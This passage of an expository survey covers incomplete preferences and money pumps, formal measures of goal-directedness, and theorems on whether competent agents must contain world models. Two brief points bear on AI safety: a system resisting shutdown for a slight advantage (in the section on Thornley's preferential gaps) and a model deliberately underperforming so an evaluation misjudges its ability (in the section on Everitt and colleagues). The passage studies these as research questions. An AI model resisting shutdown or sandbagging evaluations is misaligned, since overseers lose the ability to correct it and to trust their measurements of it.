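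An agent that has to choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences, because lacking a preference is not always the same as being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first as soon as it contains $11. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the egg and the album would need the same utility, and the egg with a dollar would then have a higher utility than the album.

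An agent with a gap in its preferences might seem easy to exploit. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. If it starts with the egg and the dollar, it can swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, so it might make both and lose a dollar.

Unlike the tea drinker, whose preferences favour every swap in its money pump, this agent can stop at either step without going against its preferences. Under a rule Thornley proposes, the agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down, so once it has given up A for B, it will refuse A-minus. It therefore ends up with either A or B, and neither is a loss by its own standards.

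Thornley argues that following this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if B were worse than A, so that it had to take C, and C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that giving up A could only lead to something worse, and would have kept A. An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming may still lose out, but Thornley attributes this to its lack of knowledge rather than its preferences.

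Thornley's dispute with Shah was partly about the meaning of "coherence theorem". Shah offered a simple theorem about an agent with a fixed price for moving between any two situations. If it would pay $2 to swap coffee for tea and $1 to swap tea for juice, it can avoid a money pump only by demanding at least $3 to go back from juice to coffee. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, and an agent without circular preferences can still have gaps in its preferences. Shah agreed that no theorem derives a utility function from the absence of dominated strategies alone, but thought that requiring this of a coherence theorem made the definition too narrow.

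The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has given money-pump arguments for all four axioms. Thornley notes that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they may fail if completeness does. Philosophers had doubted completeness before anyone applied it to AI. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity. Bradley's weaker requirement, Suzumura consistency, rules out any circle of preferences that contains at least one strict preference. It excludes the tea drinker's preferences but allows the gap between the egg and the album.

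### Would an agent close its own gaps?

Thornley has also proposed using gaps to make AI systems safer. A system that is merely indifferent about when people switch it off could resist if staying on offered even the slightest advantage. Small advantages won't make a difference to a system that has a gap between being switched off early and being switched off late, but only if the gap lasts.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a capable agent won't keep gaps in its preferences, because it can do better by committing itself to more complete ones. Wentworth had earlier defended the opposite view. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and sometimes get offers to exchange it for a different one, which either can veto. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As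 a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both would rather have pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which John gives up his veto on exchanging mushroom for anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on exchanging anchovy for pepperoni with another. They choose the probabilities so that the chance of getting anchovy stays the same. Suppose the contract changes their chances as follows, with the utilities that Wentworth and Lorell assign.

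| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility | Chance without contract | Chance with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 40% | 30% |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 30% | 40% |

John's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and David's from 1.9 to 2.0. The only change is that some of the probability of mushroom has shifted to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such improvements remain available as long as an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. Once no such gaps are left, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences.

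They admit several weaknesses. John and David have to agree about which offers are likely to come. The two men also have to plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore later offers when they accept or reject each pizza, which is a strange combination. Real contracts can also cost more to negotiate than they save.

A single agent with gaps may not contain anything like John and David, so it's less clear why it would want a contract. One possible reason comes from a debate about how agents with gaps should choose between gambles. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) defends the principle that an agent should prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes. Suppose a fair coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Each box is equally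 likely to contain the egg or the album, but the left box also contains a dollar, so by this principle the agent should take the left box.

A rival principle allows either box. If the left box contains the egg, the agent is choosing between the egg with a dollar and the album, and has no preference. If it contains the album, the agent is choosing between the album with a dollar and the egg, and again has no preference. So the right box is certain not to give the agent anything it considers worse than what the left box would give. Francis and Gustafsson reject this reasoning. If they are right, a single agent also has a reason to prefer the pizza chances under the contract. But an agent can take the dollar every time and still have no preference between the egg and the album, so the principle that favors taking the dollar doesn't require complete preferences.

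Petersen (2023) formally defends agents with gaps in their preferences in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen distinguishes an agent whose preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss from one that never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In Thornley's example, the agent with the egg and the album already meets the weaker condition, because nothing compels it to take A-minus. To meet the stronger one, it needs a rule such as Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality, which builds on Bradley's work and has the agent consider whole plans instead of one swap at a time. Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences can use this rule to avoid sequences of actions that foreseeably leave them worse off.

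This also weakens the case for the contract. John and David lose out because they judge each pizza separately. An agent that compared whole plans and followed the principle Francis and Gustafsson defend would never choose the plan with the worse chances, so it would gain nothing from a contract.

A commenter on Petersen's article objects that the rule still narrows the agent's preferences, only at the first step. This is partly true. Once the agent has chosen a plan that ends with the album, it will refuse the egg alone, just as an agent that preferred the album would, so the two may be indistinguishable within a single sequence of choices. But across separate occasions, the agent could choose the egg over the album one day and the album over the egg with a dollar the next. No single utility function fits both choices, yet the agent has lost nothing by its own standards. If Petersen's result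 holds for the situations that real systems face, an agent can avoid every foreseeable loss without having coherent goals.

### What the measures charge for

A sure loss lowers a system's score only if the test counts it. Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's weighted sum of rewards, counts lost reward. Suppose one environment is a drinks market whose program is 5 bits long, and an agent's reward there is 1, less 0.01 for every cent it loses. If the tea drinker goes round the cycle ten times, it loses 30 cents and earns 0.7 instead of 1. The environment has a weight of 1/32, so the agent's score falls by about 0.009. If the program were 20 bits long, the score would fall by only about 0.0000003. A system can therefore score very high and still be easy to exploit in complicated environments.

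Legg and Hutter's set of environments also includes markets that give a reward for every completed round of swaps, where the tea drinker does well and an agent that refuses to trade does badly. As with the trip to Paris, whether going in circles counts as a loss depends on the goal, and here the tester sets it.

The tester also supplies completeness by defining the goal with numerical rewards, because for any two totals, one is higher or they are equal. A system with the maximum score acts as if total reward were its utility function, so its choices can't reveal a gap in its preferences. But it could still have no preference of its own between the egg and the album, as long as it chose whichever earned more reward. Consistency alone doesn't raise the score, as the reward avoider showed.

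Taylor's definition would penalise the tea drinker more directly, since money is useful for almost any goal.

Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency penalizes losses less. It depends only on whether a system reaches the required skill and, if so, how much prior knowledge and experience it needed. Suppose the drinks market is a task, and the evaluator requires an average score of 0.9. A skill program that always loses five cents scores 0.95 and passes, just like one that loses nothing. A program that loses 30 cents scores 0.7 and fails, so the training that produced it adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence. Money the system loses during training doesn't count, and a few losing trades may even be the quickest way to learn the market.

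Chollet's formula does penalise learning the same thing repeatedly. The fast learner in the apple-sorting example had a difficulty of 0.6, priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.3, for a result of 1.2. If it forgets a 100-bit lesson twice and relearns it each time, the lesson counts as new on both occasions, so its experience rises by 200 bits, or 0.2 of the 1,000-bit solution. Its result falls to 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.86. This is the closest thing in Chollet's measure to a money pump, since the system repeatedly uses experience to regain something it already had. But the penalty is for forgetting, so a system that never forgot a lesson would avoid it even if its preferences about everything outside the task were circular.

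## Can goal-directedness be measured apart from ability?

Money-pump arguments don't show that every capable system has goals, so it would help to have a way to check a particular system. Any behaviour maximises some utility function (the triviality objection), so finding one doesn't show that the system has a goal. A measure of goal-directedness therefore has to compare a description that attributes a goal with one that doesn't, and the goal should count only if it makes the description shorter or the predictions better. The measure also has to distinguish a system that tries and fails from one that isn't trying.

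### Counting the cost of a goal

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure called goal-directed intelligence. A policy π has a score of at least g bits if there are some beliefs and some utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + complexity of the beliefs + g

K(π′) and K(U) are the Kolmogorov complexities of the rival policy and the utility function. The beliefs are probabilities for the possible environments, and they require more bits the further they depart from the universal prior. "Doing well" means having high expected utility under those beliefs.

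Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. A utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does has to contain the policy, so it also takes about 1,000 bits. The shortest policy that does at least as well on this utility function takes no more than 1,000 bits, because the original policy qualifies, so g is at most about zero. A policy can get a high score only if there is a short utility function on which every policy that does as well is long. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which presents a later version of the measure, interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

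Beliefs can be contrived too. An agent that expects Leike and Hutter's hell if it departs from a policy has a reason to follow that policy, however arbitrary it is. Kosoy's first formula measured the complexity of the beliefs by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This doesn't seem to be enough, because beliefs that give 99% of the weight to hell and 1% to the universal prior have a relative entropy of less than 7 bits, however long the policy is. An arbitrary table of actions could then get a high score, with reward as its supposed goal. The later version derives the beliefs from a universal machine and counts the bits needed to describe that machine. A machine that gives hell a high probability has to contain the table, so this explanation takes as many bits as the table itself.

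Another difficulty is that programs that search for an answer can be very short. Suppose a puzzle has 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers, and a 60-bit program can check an answer. A program that tries every answer until one passes the check is only a few bits longer, so a policy that solves the puzzle scores a few bits at most. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that some very agentic programs may get low scores because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple. Another of Kosoy's versions also counts memory and the logarithm of computing time, so searching 2¹⁰⁰ answers adds about 100 bits, the same as storing a 100-bit answer. If there is no better method, the puzzle-solver's score rises to about 40 bits.

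Changing the universal machine changes the basic score by at most a constant, but can completely reorder agents by universal intelligence. Kosoy's measure also looks for the goal that best fits the policy, which may differ from the tester's goal. WorstFish could therefore score about as high as Stockfish. But the measure doesn't separate pursuing a goal from being good at it. A chess beginner who badly wants to win but relies on two simple rules gets a low score, because a very short program plays just as well.

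### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two kinds of description using probability. They call a system a device if the description maps its inputs directly to outputs, and an agent if the description gives a function that the system tries to maximise. An observer starts by considering the two equally likely, and then updates:

Probability of agent = G / (G + D)

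G is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, averaged over the possible goals. D is the same quantity for the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Modelled as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it. Modelled as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. Their results give the following approximate odds.

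| Behaviour | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect route to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which compensates for the wasted steps. So a system can be inefficient and still look strongly goal-directed, which Kosoy's measure doesn't allow. But a system that makes too many mistakes looks random. The result for the random triangle means little, because guessing among the four directions would have predicted its moves better than either description.

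The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the observer favoured the device explanation until Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that switch goals. A triangle looking for the darkest corner of the grid might seem to be a device because heading for a balloon would not explain its route.

Short search programs are a problem here too. If the observer considers every possible program as a device, some of those devices will contain a planner and a goal. The observer can then describe any agent as a device by adding a fixed number of bits for the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to devices that take a long time to run. But the agent descriptions include planning without any such penalty, so everything might then look like an agent. They propose to compensate by counting the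 length of the agent's goal twice. This is a reasonable fix, but it shows how much the answer depends on how the observer weights the descriptions.

### Predicting better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares a goal with random guessing instead of with a device. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG = the maximum, over models of an agent with utility function U, of the expected value of Σ [log p(decision) − log(1 / number of options)]

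The sum is over all the system's decisions, and p(decision) is the probability the model assigned to what the system did. Each model describes an agent that achieves a certain average utility and is otherwise as random as possible. The models cover every achievable level of success, and taking the maximum selects the model that predicts the system best.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid with cheese to its left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives this move a probability of 80%, so the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A 50% guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

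A mouse that always moved away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because a model of a maximally unsuccessful agent predicts it perfectly. The paper mentions that one could give such a mouse a negative MEG score instead, which would still distinguish it from a mouse that ignores the cheese.

Suppose the mouse wants the cheese as much as ever but has a cold, and smells the right direction only 80% of the time. Its MEG falls from 0.69 to 0.19, so an observer might wrongly conclude that it cares less. If the observer compared the mouse's choices with what it smelled, the score would return to 0.69. MEG can therefore separate a lack of information from a lack of goal-directedness, but only if someone knows what the system believes. It can't separate a lack of skill from a lack of goal-directedness, as when a mouse knows where the cheese is but is bad at walking straight.

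The paper also tests MEG in a 4 × 10 grid called CliffWorld, where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As the agent made more random moves, its MEG fell towards zero. Enlarging the goal from one square to four also lowered the MEG of the best policy for that goal, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it. But MEG stayed high when the algorithm could choose the utility function itself. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the one the experimenters had set.

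MEG can also make a means look like an end. The paper proves that if a system's decisions are connected to an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system appears at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the outcome. For example, an agent that saves money only to buy a house would look at least as goal-directed towards money as towards the house, if money is the only link between its decisions and the house. So a high score for acquiring resources wouldn't show that a system wants them for their own sake.

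A system's MEG score depends heavily on which variables the goal can refer to. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal can refer to its own actions, so the paper advises against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. But if a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. Computing MEG also requires running different policies in the system's environment, which may take too much computation if the environment is large.

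### A thermostat, random moves and an obedient robot

The differences between the measures are easiest to see when all three are applied to the same systems.

A thermostat can be described as a device ("if the room is too cold, heat it") or as an agent ("keep the room near this temperature"). Orseau and colleagues use the thermostat, an example from Dennett, as a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally long. It scores near zero on Kosoy's measure because its whole policy is hardly longer than its goal. But its MEG with respect to the room's temperature can reach the maximum, because it never makes a mistake and MEG measures how much better the goal predicts its behavior than random guessing does. A simple rule would predict the thermostat just as well, but that doesn't lower its MEG.

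A system that chooses at random has a MEG of zero. It also has almost no goal-directed intelligence, because a short program that tosses coins performs just as well. A fixed list of randomly chosen actions is harder to assess, since the list may be very long. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectures that such lists rarely score high, but doesn't prove it.

The third system is a goal-conditioned agent, which receives its goal as an input. Suppose people ask a robot for tea half the time and coffee half the time, and it always brings the right drink. If the observer considers only which drink arrives, the robot's MEG is zero, because neither a preference for tea nor a preference for coffee predicts its choices better than chance. If the observer also considers the request, the goal "bring what the person asked for" predicts every choice and MEG is 0.69. The result of Orseau and colleagues'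 method also depends on which goals the observer lists. Kosoy's measure searches all computable utility functions, so it can find the goal of obeying, but it gives a high score only if fetching drinks requires a complicated policy.

| Measure | Thermostat | Random choices | Obedient robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed intelligence | Near zero | Near zero | High if obeying is difficult |
| Probability of being an agent | About 50% | 8% in the grid test | High if obeying is on the list of goals |
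| MEG | As high as possible | 0 | 0 for the drink alone, 0.69 with the request |

A high score would show that the robot reliably does as it is told, but not that it wants tea or would keep fetching tea after someone cancelled the order.

### How much of its ability does a model use?

A model can be good at measuring blocks and good at stacking them, yet build a poor tower because it didn't bother to measure carefully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to detect this by estimating a model's abilities first. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

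Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and random pairs average 15 cm. One model measures blocks accurately enough to build towers that average 17 cm, but its towers average only 16 cm, so it scores 0.5. A second model measures less accurately and could average at most 16 cm. Its towers also average 16 cm, so it scores 1 because it is using all its ability.

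To find out what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues test it on each part of the task separately. For the tower task, they ask it to estimate the height of a single block. Each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height, and the model can take any number of measurements. They then run 10,000 simulations in which they add the model's typical errors to the true heights and choose the two blocks that seem tallest. They take the average height of the resulting towers as what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities.

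In a second task, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it also has to build the towers, while random actions replace 20% of its own and 20% of the updates it receives include an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The fourth task combines all of this with measuring the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They used three, four and five blocks and ran each setting 30 times. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. All eight models tested are now far behind the best models.

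Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build.

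The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. The order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower fell and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

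The shortfall could also come from the length of the tasks, since models often do worse when they have to keep track of a long text. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they tackled the whole task alone, so length can't be the full explanation. Models might also lack the ability to combine their skills. The researchers read the records and found that the models nearly always had the right general plan, though on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

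A deeper weakness is that the method infers ability from performance on smaller tasks, which also require effort. If a model is equally careless with single blocks and whole towers, its estimated ability will be too low and it may score 1. A system that deliberately did badly on everything could get the same score. Everitt and colleagues assume that smaller tasks need less goal-directedness, which is plausible for ordinary carelessness but not for deliberate underperformance.

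The score also applies only to the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to give short answers or finish quickly, and taking fifty measurements would conflict with that. A low score could therefore mean that the model has weak goals or that it is pursuing a different goal well.

### Behaviour or internal structure?

All these measures depend only on behaviour, so two systems that always behave alike get the same score. Some researchers think this is correct, since on Dennett's view the point of ascribing goals is to predict behaviour. Others reply that nobody observes everything a system would do, and that knowing how it works helps to predict the rest. For example, AlphaGo normally searches through possible continuations, but one of its neural networks can play well without searching. An observer who knows which of the two is playing can better predict its moves in an unusual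 position.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* accepts part of this criticism. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. A goal may also predict behaviour well in familiar situations only because it coincides with the system's real goal there. The paper suggests that reverse-engineering a neural network might avoid these problems, but considers behavioural methods more practical for now.

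In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs through a maze to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its behaviour fits all three. If there are two mice, each may be reacting to what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become intractable. Examining the mouse's brain may not help, because the mouse might be searching only for something yellow, and different brains could pursue cheese in entirely different ways.

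To support the last point, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside larger systems, since researchers can also study a network's activity while it runs, which may be much easier to interpret than its weights.

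Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, and they recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations instead. Orseau and colleagues would accept the first point, since they call their own measure subjective. But a measure that depends on the observer's assumptions can still yield testable predictions. The objection about cheese and hunger is partly a reason to run more experiments, such as offering the mouse bread.

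*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to find its way to a goal square on grids of up to 15 × 15 squares. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. It also collected a key whenever it needed one to open a door. When there was no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

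To find out whether the model's mistakes came from false beliefs, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps got about 70% of the squares right, and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the map. As in the case of the mouse with a cold, the model may have been heading for where it thought the goal was.

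Some of this agreement must be coincidence, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. Overall, the reconstructed maps predicted 82.5% of the model's moves, while the real grid predicted about 87%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the maps did worse because they reduced the model's imprecise representation of where each thing is to a single location. When the maps allowed several likely locations, they accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did, though this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

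It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that Arghal and colleagues found. When they altered its activity in a single layer to represent a new position for the goal or the model, its choices didn't change. Its choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The reconstructed map might be a by-product of reading the grid, with little effect on how the model chooses its moves. To rule this out, someone would need to change a model's apparent belief about where the goal is and see it head in the new direction.

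## What must a broadly competent system contain?

Arghal and colleagues had to examine a model's internal activity to find its map of the grid. Such a search would be unnecessary if someone could prove that any system that performs well enough must contain a map. Researchers call such results selection theorems, and in *Selection Theorems* (2021) John Wentworth proposed a programme to find more of them. "Selection" here means any process that keeps what works and discards the rest, such as natural selection, the training of a neural network or competition between businesses. Wentworth wants to know what form an agent's goals and beliefs take under selection, and how they connect to each other and to the brain or computer that holds them.

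One of Wentworth's examples is the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets. Suppose many gamblers bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Those who stake everything on heads each time have the highest expected winnings but are certain to go broke eventually. Those who always stake a fifth of their money on heads gain about 2% a round in the long run, more than they would with any other fixed share. After enough rounds, the gamblers who stake about a fifth will hold nearly all the money. They bet as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth, but this doesn't show that they want to, since some may have chosen a fifth out of superstition.

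Wentworth also counts the coherence theorems as selection theorems, since a process that discards wasteful agents should leave consistent ones. But he thinks their hidden assumptions are too strong to fit humans. Shah commented that the programme probably wouldn't show that intelligence alone leads to catastrophe, but might clarify how AI systems will behave.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. If the title were accurate, every competent controller would contain a model of whatever it controls.

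*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) argues that the theorem proves much less. The theorem defines a good regulator as one that minimises the entropy of the outcome, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, such a regulator must respond to each situation with one fixed action, because choosing at random could only make the outcome less predictable. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed rule as a model, but the rule may prescribe the same action in every situation. If a greenhouse stays at exactly 20°C in any weather as long as its vent is shut, a nail that holds the vent shut is a perfect regulator, though it is hardly a model of the weather. A device that kept the greenhouse at a steady 60°C and killed every plant would be just as good by this standard, since entropy doesn't depend on whether the outcome is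 desirable.

Wentworth has tried to repair the theorem. His "Gooder Regulator Theorem", listed in *Some existing selection theorems*, gives conditions under which an agent must learn a model of its world.

### Extracting a world model from behaviour

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a result closer to the claim in the 1970 title. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each next state of the environment is, given the current state and the agent's action. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully and that it can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent always has at least two actions and that the probabilities don't change over time.

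The agent is goal-conditioned, like the robot that fetches tea or coffee on request. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these in a fixed order, or a choice between such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either carry out a series of repairs, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

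The theorem requires the agent to be competent, but not to satisfy any axioms of rationality. It limits the agent's regret, which is how far its performance falls short of the best achievable. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect robot would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

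√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of 0.7, the formula gives these limits.

| Goal depth | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Depth can make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still contain an accurate model if it does so on goals with 10,000 steps. This guarantee is less useful for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 attempts, the limit on the model's error at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, or five times the event's probability, so the agent may not know that the event can happen.

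For example, suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know this figure offers the robot a choice of two goals for ten pushes, either to have the door open at most r times or to have it open more than r times. The robot has to show its choice by its first action, such as turning left or right. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect robot therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 6 or less and "at most r" when r is 7 or more. From this switch alone, the researcher can work out that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

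A less competent robot may switch goals at the wrong value of r, but the error must be small. If δ is 0.5, it may choose the worse goal when r is 6 or 7, because that goal is still more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. It can't do so when r is 5 or 8, because the worse goal is then less than a fifth as likely to succeed as the better one.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more competent agents. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. The extracted models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Their average error fell in proportion to 1/√n, like the limit in the theorem. This suggests low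 average regret may be enough, at least in a small environment.

An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need a world model. A robot that must open a door with its first action needs to know only which action is most likely to open it. If no other action is more likely to work, pushing is the best choice whether it works 70% of the time or once in a million times. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer a useful bound on any single transition probability from the behaviour of even a perfect short-sighted agent.

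The theorem shows that a competent agent contains a model only in the weak sense that its choices carry enough information to reconstruct the environment. It doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A giant lookup table, like Blockhead's, would meet the condition if its entries were good enough. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that a table doesn't avoid modelling, because anything that picks the best action in a wide range of circumstances must in effect predict what each action would lead to. A system could fill gaps in its table by guessing from similar cases, but this fails when features of the environment interact in unexpected ways. That is a good reason to expect systems that meet many new situations to work out consequences as they go. But a complete table would have no gaps, and the extraction procedure couldn't distinguish it from a planner.

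The model may also leave out some causal relationships. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment requires less knowledge. If a barometer always falls as a storm arrives, an agent can plan for both without knowing whether one causes the other. It needs that knowledge only if someone might tamper with the barometer.

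### Theorems with weaker assumptions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't observe everything. For these agents δ must be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin between "at most r" and "more than r" would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, even though its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

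Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't act at random. Suppose a robot would rather aim for the door to open three times in a row than to stay shut once, but would rather aim for it to stay shut once than to open four times in a row. If the robot is perfect, we can infer from these two choices that the door opens between about 68% and 72% of the time. With goals of this kind, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

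The extension to hidden states covers even environments in which every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. To choose well between "at most seven openings" and "more than seven", a robot that can't see the door still has to know the odds. It may then achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing the hidden world.

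Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that regret is low on average over a set of tests, so the agent may fail some of them badly. Each test comes down to a bet on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. If the likelier outcome has a probability of 1/2 + m, then

Regret = probability of betting on the less likely outcome × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For an outcome with a 90% chance, m is 0.4, and an agent that makes the wrong bet a tenth of the time has a regret of about 0.09. For an outcome with a 52% chance, an agent that makes the wrong bet every time has a regret of only about 0.08. An agent with low regret therefore has to be right about clear cases, but it can often be wrong when the chance is close to 50%.

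Nayebi derives several things that an agent must have from this formula. In a fully observed environment, low average regret on choices like those about the door requires an approximate world model. When the agent can't observe everything, it must still be able to predict what it will observe. Plain bets show only which outcome the agent considers more likely. A tester can find the probability the agent assigns to an event by offering it a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds, then varying the odds until the agent changes its choice.

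The world model doesn't have to answer every "what if" question about the past. Suppose two machines each have a button and a lamp, and a hidden coin toss decides whether the lamp lights. Pressing the button does nothing on the first machine and reverses the result on the second. Both lamps light half the time whether or not anyone presses the button, so an agent can predict the lamp equally well without knowing which machine it has. But if the lamp lit without a press, a press would have left it dark on the second machine and made no difference on the first.

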